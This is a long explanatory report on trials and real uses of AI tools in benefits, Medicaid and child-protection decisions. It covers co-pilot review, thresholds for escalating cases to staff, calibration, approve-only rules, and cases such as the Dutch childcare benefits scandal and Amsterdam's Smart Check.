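Magesh and colleagues think the tool could still help when claims surge and agencies hire many new staff. That is plausible, but the trial included neither a surge nor new staff. The model's lead over the original questions rests on 90 comparisons and could be chance, since a gap that size would appear about one time in 10 if there were no real difference. The researchers also report signs that the tool reduced variation between adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find new topics. Reviewers had rated the pair's unaided drafts below their colleagues', and that gap disappeared when the two used the tool. This would matter to claimants if it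 held up, because the result of a claim should not depend on which adjudicator handles it. So far the evidence covers only these two people, whom the researchers singled out by their survey answers.

The adjudicators sent 22% of the model's drafts unchanged, discarded only 1%, and edited most of the rest. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the adjudicators relied on the tool neither too much nor too little. The test was easier than the one in Los Angeles because nobody deliberately put errors in the drafts, and leaving a question off a list is a different kind of error from making a false statement about medical deductions.

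### Child protection: a score that social workers discussed

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied decisions about whether a Colorado county should investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, rather than decisions about benefits. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review the latest reports. They read out what the caller said, look up the family's history and agree on what to do. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

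The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. It was a statistical risk model, not a language model. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare services and did not use the new allegation. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to the team or hidden. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they were free to ignore it.

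Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills also combined six hospital measures associated with maltreatment into one index, which improved slightly, and the equivalent probability was about 5%. They chose the six measures before the trial but not the method of combining them, and the result is weaker under some other methods. All six measures moved in the right direction. The evidence favours a real benefit, but not strongly.

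Surprisingly, teams using the score investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, but they made better choices about which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate were safer afterwards than equivalent children in the comparison group. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

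With a score available, social workers more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something was new or had happened before in the teams' notes, which may explain why the score helped. Grimon and Mills think it spared people from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those that took 15 minutes or more to discuss. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score simply reminded people to think about the family's past.

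Without the tool, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with low scores than other children with low scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score, although many agencies have worried that such scores would increase racial disparities. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### When people and a tool together beat either alone

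People and a tool are complementary if they do better together than either would alone. Gosciak and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others, which found that combinations of people and AI tend to perform worse than the better of the two alone.

The Los Angeles caseworkers did better with a chatbot than without one, but worse than the chatbot alone. The Colorado adjudicators who used the tool did better than the model alone, but no better than colleagues without the tool. On average, neither combination outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone.

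The child-protection teams may have done better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They did better with the score than without it, but the trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires investigations in some cases whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, for example that children whom the teams investigated, but whose scores were below that cutoff, would have come to no extra harm without an investigation. Even so, the teams with the tool did slightly better under realistic assumptions, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm alone would not have beaten the teams, but weaker evidence for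 the claim in the paper's abstract that the combination would outperform automation.

Grimon and Mills credit two features of the arrangement. The social workers had information the tool lacked, because the score summarised the past and only the team had heard the new allegation. Staff also knew what went into the score, which helped them judge when it was irrelevant. The Los Angeles caseworkers were in a much worse position, because they had no information about the client that the chatbot lacked and nothing to check its answers against. They could improve on those answers only if they knew the rules better than the chatbot did.

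The other feature is that people discussed the score in a group, where a colleague may question a conclusion that one person would have accepted. There is little evidence that discussion helped. The benefits seemed larger in bigger teams, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, and nobody made the decisions alone for comparison. The researchers did not vary the information available to the tool either, so both features are reasonable but untested explanations.

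If the first explanation is right, it affects how an agency should divide the work on a claim like the packer's. A tool that presents the packer's wage records and earlier claims lets the caseworker add what only she heard in the interview. A tool that reads the whole file, including the interview notes, and recommends a denial leaves the caseworker much less to add. But restricting what a tool can read may make it less accurate, and the agency would have to find out whether the caseworker makes up for the lost accuracy.

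People can also gain from a tool by following its recommendations. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report on 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland, where officials place each family or individual in one of 26 cantons. This is not a benefits determination either, since everyone in the trial already had protection and would be placed somewhere. Half the cases got a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts employment. The rest got a canton drawn at random within the same quotas, which approximates the usual procedure. Officers saw the same screen in both groups and didn't know which kind of recommendation they had.

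Officers followed 97% of the recommendations. Three years later, about 53% of the cases with an algorithmic recommendation had an adult in work, compared with 48% of the others. Since officers changed so few recommendations of either kind, the gain must have come almost entirely from the algorithm. Bansak and colleagues found no clear benefit for people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted the labour market that the algorithm's data came from. Officers could hardly have noticed this, because they looked at one case at a time and the employment results took years to arrive.

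### Determinations, caseloads and habits

None of these researchers measured whether eligible people received benefits. The Los Angeles trial used a test score that treated telling an eligible client she doesn't qualify the same as any other mistake. The Colorado trial evaluated only draft questions, which were never sent to claimants. Magesh and colleagues suggest that later studies should count rounds of questions, the time to a determination and the appeal rate, but these measures would still miss wrongful denials that nobody contests.

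The two benefits trials also did not reproduce the pressure of a caseload. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no client waiting, and the Colorado adjudicators handled 10 old claims a week. Pressure could make a tool more valuable, because tired staff have more to gain from a decent first draft, but it could also make them check its output less. The child-protection teams worked under pressure, with only minutes for most decisions, but the researchers did not vary the workload, so the trial does not show how much workload mattered.

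Agencies are buying tools of this kind. According to Axios, Florida lawmakers put an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget. Government Executive (2026) reports that Code for America and Anthropic plan tools to help benefits workers answer policy questions, review documents and draft letters. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes early positive feedback on an assistant that fills in application forms. Such feedback is useful, but it doesn't show that a tool saves much time, since all eight Colorado adjudicators liked one that saved them four seconds a draft.

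People's behaviour may also change as they get used to a tool, and short trials tend to miss this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from a habituation effect, which is how much that first effect changes once somebody has used the tool on every earlier decision. They also define a skilling effect, which is how a person who has used the tool performs without it, compared with somebody who never had it. The skilling effect would reflect both any loss of a caseworker's own judgement and anything they had learned from the tool.

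Repeated use can also distort a trial's main result. The Colorado adjudicators switched between weeks with and without the tool. If a topic the tool suggested one week taught an adjudicator to ask about it unprompted the next, their unaided work would improve and the trial would understate the tool's effect. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial also handled child-protection cases both with and without scores, and Grimon and Mills accept that any such learning would make their estimate too low. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some staff the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and starting or stopping its use on different dates for the rest. A large benefits agency that is introducing a tool office by office could do much of this at little extra cost if it chose at random which offices went first and kept a few without the tool until the results were in.

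## Automation with escalation: how cases are sorted between the machine and staff

Co-pilot review takes a caseworker's time on every file, including the many that the software would have got right, and the Los Angeles trial showed that caseworkers may still reject correct advice. Automation with escalation saves much of that time by sending only some cases to staff. A claimant whose wrongful denial is not among them is no better off than under appeals-based review.

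### Six ways to sort cases

The simplest sorting rule checks whether the data are complete and consistent. Software compares the claimant's form with wage records and uploaded documents, and sends the file to a person if it finds a blank field or a mismatch, such as a month of wages that a warehouse packer lists but her employer never reported. But if she leaves out a short earlier job because she assumes it doesn't count, and that employer never reported it either, the sources agree and the file goes through. A file with perfect data also goes through when the eligibility rule is misprogrammed.

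A mismatch sometimes creates work for the claimant first, rather than for a caseworker. MACPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid, describes an example in *Federal Requirements and State Options Enrollment and Renewal Procedures* (2017). If a state cannot renew someone's cover from the data it holds, and she qualifies under the tax-based income test, the state sends her a partly completed form. The state must still consider every other route to eligibility before it ends her cover.

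An agency can also sort cases by the model's confidence, its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. If the agency's cutoff is 90% and a language model concludes with 88% confidence that the packer quit, the file goes to a person. Under this rule, a wrong answer with confidence above the cutoff never goes to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes scoring the chance that all the critical facts in a document are right, instead of scoring each fact separately. If software reads each of 10 figures on a pay slip correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole slip right only about 90% of the time.

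A risk score estimates the chance that a case contains an error, and staff review the cases with the highest scores. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation study, bases the score on household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the benefit relative to the maximum, and the time since the last approval. State analysts add other signals, according to *QC Data Workshop* (Better Government Lab, 2026), a summary of a meeting of staff from 15 states. One state looks for amounts that end in round numbers.

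A case that looks ordinary but contains an unusual mistake gets a low score and stays with the machine. Wrongful denials are a bigger gap, because the federal audit records that Chohlas-Wood uses to train the model cover only households that receive SNAP. The model can learn to recognize underpayments, but it has no examples of eligible people whom a state refused.

An agency that sorts by claim type decides who will handle each type before anybody applies. It might give the earnings test to a rules engine and every dispute over how a job ended to staff. According to *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development must identify the legal risks before it automates a discretionary decision, and must involve a person substantially wherever it cannot reduce bias enough. Sorting by claim type fails when a hard case looks like an easy one. If a warehouse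 has treated a packer as a contractor, her claim simply appears to fail the earnings test, and nobody considers whether she was really an employee.

Claimants can also ask for a person, ideally before the decision. This can bring out facts that only the claimant knows, such as a circumstance the form has no box for. In New Zealand, a person must always be available as an alternative when software decides on child support payments, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025). Claimants are unlikely to ask if they don't know that software is deciding or if they fear that asking will delay their money.

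Finally, an agency can sort by outcome, letting the machine approve claims but sending every proposed denial to staff. Staff then never see claims approved by mistake. They also don't see awards that are too low, unless the agency treats a partial award as a denial.

### Deriving the escalation threshold

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) explains how to choose a confidence cutoff for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer, which engineers call a reject option. If declining always does the same amount of harm, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below that harm divided by the harm of a mistake. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works this out for a yes-or-no question. If declining is a fifth as harmful as a mistake, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is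 above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and decline in between.

A fixed penalty for referring a case does not account for the possibility that the person who receives it is also wrong, perhaps more often on some cases than others. Research on "learning to defer", in which a model passes some cases to an expert, takes these errors into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that if only accuracy matters, a model should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. They also allow for an added penalty for asking the expert. The loss function in *To Ask or Not to Ask* likewise includes both the expert's errors and a penalty for each query.

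For a benefits case, let *p* be the machine's chance of error, *h* the person's chance of error, *L* the harm of a wrong decision, and *c* the cost of a review. If the machine decides, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person decides, it is *hL* + *c*. Review is therefore worthwhile when

(*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

Rearranged, this gives the escalation threshold, the estimated chance of machine error above which the case goes to a person:

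*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

If staff would be wrong 5% of the time, a wrong decision does $600 of harm, and a review costs $25, a case should go to staff when the machine's chance of error is above 5% plus 25/600, or about 9.2%. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a reviewer's wages and benefits come to $40 an hour, so $25 pays for about 37 minutes of review.

| Harm of a wrong decision (*L*) | Escalation threshold |
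|---|---|
| $200 | 17.5% |
| $600 | 9.2% |
| $3,000 | 5.8% |
| $20,000 | 5.1% |

The threshold falls as the stakes rise, but it never drops below 5%, because escalating a case to someone more likely than the model to get it wrong would add errors. *h* therefore matters as much as *p*, and agencies seldom know either for a single case. A caseworker who can phone the packer's supervisor may be far better than a model at working out why the job ended, but no better at adding up wages.

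Choosing *L* is partly a political decision. The claimant bears most of the harm of a wrongful denial, while the agency pays for the review. An agency that counted only the costs in its own budget would set *L* near zero and have almost no reason to review denials.

### Sorting 10,000 claims

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply, and the machine alone would wrongly deny 500 of them. The agency sends staff the 2,000 files with the lowest confidence, which contain 300 of the 500 errors. Staff decide those files themselves and wrongly deny 6%, or 120 people. The machine decides the other 8,000 files without staff review and wrongly denies 200 people. Wrongful denials fall from 500 to 320.

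The reviews cost $50,000 and prevent 180 wrongful denials, worth $108,000 at $600 each. If staff had decided all 10,000 claims with the same 6% error rate, they would have wrongly denied 600 people, so in this example the split does better than either the machine or the staff alone. The split works because the machine is wrong on 15% of the files it passes to staff and only 2.5% of those it keeps.

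The 200 people whose files nobody opened can still appeal. With the 10% appeal rate and 80% reversal rate from an earlier example, appeals would correct 16 of those denials.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Wrongful denials by the machine | Wrongful denials by staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Confidence unrelated to error, so the 2,000 files contain only 100 errors | 400 | 120 | 520 |
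| 100 of the 300 errors leave no trace in the file | 200 | 214 | 414 |
| Staff are rushed and err in 15% of files | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Staff can review only 1,000 files, which contain 190 errors | 310 | 60 | 370 |

### Badly calibrated confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 2,000 files that staff review are in effect a random sample, and the agency pays for those reviews but ends up with more wrongful denials than the machine would have made alone.

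*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how language models choose between acting on a prediction and passing it to a person. Eight models used records of real decisions to predict outcomes such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled. The researchers inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, but true accuracy was only 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

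The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. Two escalated half their cases only when accuracy fell to about 55%, while four did so when it was still above 90%, and a model's size did not predict this threshold. These are small or older models by the standards of late 2026, and none of the tasks was a benefits decision. Still, the differences are large enough that an agency switching models could unintentionally change its escalation policy.

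DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one model to compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. It made the right choice almost every time when the prompt included the accuracy to expect for that type of case, but only about 84% of the time when the prompt left out that figure and the model made up its own. Training had taught it to apply a formula like the one above, but it still needed a reliable value for *p*.

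A steady bias is easier to deal with than a random one because an agency can measure it and correct for it. If a model always understates its chance of error by five points, the 9.2% threshold lets through every case with a true risk of up to 14.2%. But the correction may stop working if the cases change. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes earlier research in which raw confidence became unreliable when the questions changed, and a new work requirement in SNAP could change the cases in this way.

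A model's confidence can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence to each file in a batch, and 92% of its answers are right. It is right for 97% of the claimants in a group that makes up four fifths of the batch, and for 72% of the rest. Each file's estimated risk is 8%, which is below the threshold for escalation, so none go to staff, even though the smaller group's true risk is 28%.

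A different problem arises when the model is less certain about a group, for instance because of patchy work records. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this under UK law, using lending and the risk of reoffending as case studies. In the lending example, applicants from under-represented groups are sent to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. In benefits, a slower process can mean weeks without money. The researchers argue that hiding an uncertain prediction from staff is harder to defend legally than showing it with a warning, though they do not know whether the warning improves decisions.

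### Facts that leave no trace

Some errors come from facts that are not in the file. Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI tool could spot a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a pay slip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In his simulation of 27 states and districts with estimated payment error rates of 6% or more, staff who checked only the AI's flags brought 19 below 6%, staff who worked from risk scores brought down 25, and a combination of the two brought down 26. When he varied the kinds of error the AI could detect, the number brought below 6% by checking its flags alone ranged from 14 to all 27.

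These figures rest on assumptions about a tool that nobody has tested in casework, and they cover wrong payments, not wrongful denials. But the comparison shows why an agency might want more than one sorting rule. A risk score can flag a household that is likely to have left something out, even if every document in the file agrees, because similar households have often done so.

The person who receives such a case has to ask a question, because rereading the file will not help. The Better Government Lab summary notes that interviewers may be reluctant to ask some questions, and that AI tools may miss the resulting gaps entirely. The missing fact may also help the claimant, such as a medical cost she didn't know she could deduct. In the table, staff who only reread the file miss all 100 errors of this kind and get 6% of the other 1,900 files wrong, for a total of 214 errors.

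The agency may never find out about errors in the cases it leaves to the machine. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that when people review only the cases an algorithm sends them, the algorithm gets corrections on those cases alone. In the example, staff corrections would show the agency 300 machine errors and none of the other 200. To find those, the agency would have to check the automated decisions, and the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that the three agencies it examined did few such checks.

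### Queues and staffing

If claims rise and staffing doesn't, a fixed threshold for passing cases to staff can create a backlog. Suppose an agency receives 2,500 claims a week and passes 500 to staff, the most they can decide. If layoffs raise claims to 3,500 a week and the threshold stays the same, staff receive 700 a week. After 10 weeks, 2,000 files are waiting, which is four weeks' work. The facts in those files can also go out of date. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* warns that when staff are slow to process changes in income or expenses, cases can sit in a queue with the errors already in them.

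Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds work badly under such conditions on social media platforms, where algorithms decide which posts human moderators see. They propose weighing the harm of leaving a post unreviewed against the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts, based on how many are already waiting. In the benefits formula, *c* would then grow with the queue. If each extra file causes $15 of harm through delay, *c* rises to $40 and the threshold rises from 9.2% to 11.7%.

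This makes sense if staff numbers cannot change, but it reduces human review during a recession, when more people depend on the decisions. The analogy with social media is also imperfect, because a post can stay online while it waits for review, but a new claimant usually has no benefit to live on.

An agency may also raise the threshold only because it is short of staff. If the threshold goes from 9.2% to 15% while the cost of a review stays the same, the agency is acting as though a wrong decision did $250 of harm instead of $600. It may never have discussed that figure, because the change looks like a technical adjustment. The financial document paper explicitly includes the limit on review capacity in its calculation, so people can at least see what the limit costs.

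Most of the state analysts at the SNAP workshop preferred models whose flags were usually right to models that caught every error, because reviewers have little time. Ideally, they said, unflagged cases would "go straight through to processing". States also have a strong motive to use reviewers' time on payment errors, because the new SNAP penalties don't count wrongful denials. *Is This Working?*, by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, estimates from past error rates that the penalties will cost states about $10 billion a year in total.

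### Staff who see only the hard cases

Automating 80% of cases removes less than 80% of the work when the cases left for staff are the slower ones. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 cases are hard and take 40 minutes each, while the rest take 10 minutes each. Staff would need about 2,670 hours to decide them all. If the machine decides every easy case, staff still need about 1,330 hours for the hard ones, half the original total. An agency that cut staff time by 80% would leave its staff only 16 minutes for each 40-minute case.

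Staff's work also becomes harder each day, because they no longer have simple claims between the difficult ones. In the worked example, staff who are wrong 15% of the time do no better on the escalated files than the machine would have, so the $50,000 spent on reviews does not reduce errors. The relevant *h* is their error rate on these files under this workload. An average from the years when they handled every kind of claim will probably be too low.

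Staff may also lose skill or never gain it. Analysts from one state at the workshop found that experienced workers made fewer errors, while analysts from another saw no clear effect of experience, except that junior caseworkers got simpler tasks. If the machine takes those tasks, new staff lose the cases people usually learn on, and experienced staff see fewer ordinary claims to compare an odd one with. This risk is plausible, but neither state's analysis tested it. Martin and colleagues note that regular human review of a random sample of AI outputs also helps an agency keep its expertise.

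### Machines that may approve but not deny

Under an approve-only rule, software can grant a benefit but cannot refuse one. Scotland automates benefit decisions only when the result favours the claimant and passes most other cases to a caseworker, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a similar rule for distributing humanitarian aid, under which the system "may not reject anyone on its own".

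The threshold formula alone does not lead to this rule. However great the harm, it leaves a denial with the machine if the machine is less likely than a person to be wrong. It does support different thresholds for approvals and denials, because the harms differ. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single rule is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, which is another reason for separate thresholds.

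The approve-only rule goes further because it does not use the estimate of *p*. It sends every denial to staff, even when the machine's confidence is too high. Staff therefore also receive the wrongful denials, which are the mistakes agencies have least reason to look for.

In the example, staff would review all of the machine's proposed denials, including the 500 wrongful ones. Suppose another 3,000 applicants are ineligible, and the machine proposes to deny 2,850 of them and wrongly approves 150. Staff then receive 3,350 proposed denials. If they uphold 20% of the wrongful ones, 100 eligible people are denied benefits, compared with 320 under the confidence rule.

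The rule's drawback is the 150 wrong approvals, which cost $180,000 at $200 a month for six months. The agency may later ask for the money back, and someone who reported her income honestly could then owe $1,200 that she has already spent on food. A demand for repayment is also an adverse decision, so the rule fully protects claimants only if it covers those demands too. MiDAS and Robodebt both did their damage when software searched for past overpayments.

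Some outcomes are hard to classify as favourable or unfavourable. *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* reports on a UK case in which, according to the claimant's lawyers, software directed officials to approve landlords' requests automatically. Each approval meant a deduction from a tenant's benefit. Ranking causes a related difficulty when money is limited, because a household at the bottom of the list may get nothing even though nobody has rejected it.

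Software can also fail to approve someone without proposing a denial. For two of Scotland's Best Start Grant payments, the system first checks whether the family receives Scottish Child Payment. If not, it takes no further action, and the family has to apply. A family that doesn't know it has to apply gets no money and has no refusal it can appeal.

The staff who handle proposed denials also work under the conditions that weaken co-pilot review. In the example, 85% of the proposals are correct, so a caseworker who approves them all will usually be right. Each file also comes with the machine's finding that the claimant does not qualify. If hurried caseworkers catch only 40% of the wrongful denials, 300 remain, nearly as many as under the confidence rule, though a person has approved each one.

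## Escalation in practice: automatic approvals, fraud flags and error checks

Medicaid renewals come close to an approve-only system. The state first checks data it already has access to, such as wage records and SNAP files, and renews a person's coverage if they show that she still qualifies. Otherwise it sends her a form, and staff decide from what she returns. Software doesn't refuse anyone in this process, but in 2023 nearly half a million people lost coverage because of how states had programmed the first check.

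### Medicaid renewals in 2023

States kept nearly everyone enrolled in Medicaid during the pandemic, and from April 2023 they had to recheck who was eligible. Over the following year and a half they ended cover for more than 25 million people. KFF, a health research organisation, classed about 69% of these cases as procedural, which usually means that the person did not return a form. Some of those people had other insurance by then or earned too much to qualify, but in a procedural case nobody at the agency has judged whether the person is still eligible.

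The programming fault was that many states' software tested the household as a whole, although a child can qualify for Medicaid at a higher family income than a parent can. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mother earns $2,600 a month and the limit is $2,000 for her and $5,000 for her children. The wage data are enough to renew the children's coverage at once, and only the mother needs to send evidence. In such cases, the software held back everyone's renewal and the state sent the family a form. If the family did not return the form, the children lost their coverage too, even though the state already had the data to renew it.

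In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told states to look for this fault. The next month it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found it, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their cover back. A caseworker who opened one of these files could have seen that the children qualified, but none had a reason to, because the software had referred the problem to the family.

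The number of people who must complete a form to keep their coverage can change quickly. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes Kern Family Health Care, a Californian health plan whose chief executive said that about 80% of enrolments renewed automatically under the pandemic rules, and that the share halved as those rules expired. The plan now uses an AI phone agent called Angelica, which has made more than 800,000 calls to remind members to renew and to book them appointments with staff. County officials still determine eligibility.

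Kern's renewal rate was 94.9% in April 2026, but the plan had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that is due to the calls. Reminder calls are still a sensible use of AI, because a mistaken reminder does much less harm than a mistaken denial. The plan also has a financial incentive to make the calls work, since it earns its money from people who stay enrolled.

### Benefits without an application

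Estonia and Norway have taken automatic approval further for families with children. In Estonia since 2019, once parents register a birth, the state's software looks up which family benefits they qualify for and sends them an offer, which they confirm online. In Norway, parents of most children born in the country receive child benefit without applying.

This works because the state already records the birth, the address and the child's age. Checking them takes little judgement, unlike settling a dispute about how a job ended. Staff deal mainly with families whose circumstances aren't clear from the registers, such as parents who have recently moved from abroad. Those families may have to notice for themselves that they haven't received an offer, a gap that Scotland's Best Start Grant also leaves.

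Caseworkers don't review ordinary cases, so they can't disagree with the software. If a register lists a child at the wrong address, the agency learns of the error from a parent's complaint or a later check, and parents who were paid too much have less reason to complain.

### Medicaid work requirements from January 2027

American states are about to automate a much harder decision: whether people meet Medicaid's new work requirement. Under the 2025 budget law, adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, or prove that they are exempt, and states must recheck their eligibility at least twice a year. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for this and 21 more are considering it.

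The article summarises advice from Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and the doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy. They would let software approve people automatically when the facts are objective and the data reliable, such as whether somebody lives in a county with high unemployment. A language model could extract hours from a scanned payslip or a diagnosis from a doctor's notes, and refer uncertain cases to staff. They consider it riskier to let AI decide who is "medically frail", an exemption that depends on whether a condition significantly impairs somebody's ability to work.

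Automatic approval could protect many people here, even if the state judges no case more carefully, because fewer people would have to send evidence. Suppose a state has to check 100,000 adults, and its data confirm that 70,000 are working or exempt. The other 30,000 must send evidence, and if a quarter of them do not, 7,500 lose cover. If better matching confirms 85,000, only 15,000 need to respond, and at the same response rate 3,750 lose cover.

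About 18,000 people lost coverage within months when Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018. A survey by Harvard researcher Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Software that treats missing evidence as proof that someone isn't working would remove eligible people in the same way, but faster.

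When data are incomplete, a state also has to choose which error to risk. A cautious setting keeps more ineligible people enrolled and could expose the state to federal enforcement, while a strict one cuts off more eligible people. Mello and Nagireddy argue that predictive tools will make this choice explicit. States have little time to test either setting. Thirty plan to stay with their existing vendors, and 16 of those use a company whose earlier Medicaid eligibility systems made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

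### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A fraud model flags people as suspicious for an official to review, unlike renewal software, which is used to find grounds for approval. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, began using such a model in 2013. The model was trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

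Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials got no information about why an application had scored highly. Without it, an official has to search the whole file for something wrong. A missing signature or a slightly inaccurate number of childcare hours can then seem to explain the score, even if it had no effect on it. She also cannot tell when the model has relied on something irrelevant or discriminatory, so she has no good reason to overrule its score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong also struggled to get an answer.

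The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back for a small fault, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud teams also treated parents as suspects because they had used a particular childcare agency, and stopped their payments without properly examining each case. An accurate, well-explained score would not have prevented that or softened the repayment rule. The scandal is still strong evidence about what reviewers need to know, because the officials had the authority to clear a family but lacked the information to see that they should.

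### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for checking welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with real problems. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. The designers chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score, so caseworkers could see why it had flagged somebody.

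The first version did not use nationality, but it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, since other characteristics can correlate with nationality. The team reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap shrank in tests.

In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, without finding more cases that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

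The pilot was small, and the results for each group must have rested on even fewer cases. But the comparison was the right one, because a model that leads staff to investigate more people without finding anything extra burdens applicants for no gain. The reversal of the bias also shows why tests on old data were not enough, since new applicants differed from the people in the training files, whom staff had chosen to investigate.

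### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

People who claim Universal Credit in the UK usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, a loan against it. DWP uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay.

In February 2024 DWP tested whether the model treated groups differently. The Guardian reported the results that December, after DWP released the documents to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The test found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. DWP withheld details such as which age groups fared worse, and had not yet tested for bias by race or sex.

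The department considered it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, partly because a person always makes the final decision. Human review would reduce the harm if staff cleared wrongly flagged people quickly, but it would not remove it, since an applicant who has no income for five weeks may go without food while somebody checks her request. The published results cover whom the model selected, not how often staff disagreed with it or how long each check took.

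Human checks can also preserve a bias in the data. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants commit fraud at the same rate, but a model flags 500 people from one group and 1,000 from the other for staff to check. If staff find fraud in 10% of the people they check in each group, they record 50 cases in the first group and 100 in the second. A model trained on those totals without adjusting for the number of checks will rate the second group as riskier, even if staff decided every case correctly.

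### Checking SNAP cases before payment

Error checks review cases that caseworkers have already decided. States are buying them to avoid SNAP penalties that begin in October 2027 under the 2025 budget law. A state will pay 5% of benefit costs if its payment error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. A state that issues $3 billion a year in benefits could therefore owe $150 million at an error rate of 6% and nothing at 5.9%. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution analysis that found 35 states could have to pay based on their 2025 error rates.

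States with particularly high error rates can delay the payments for up to two years, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. A state that improves slightly may therefore have to pay sooner. A Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay the start for the other states.

Michigan, whose error rate was nearly 10%, has begun using a tool called MiCARA to read cases before it issues benefits. The tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies. The state told States Newsroom that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Applicants learn that the state may check their details through data matching and review, but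 this does not tell them that an AI tool has read their case.

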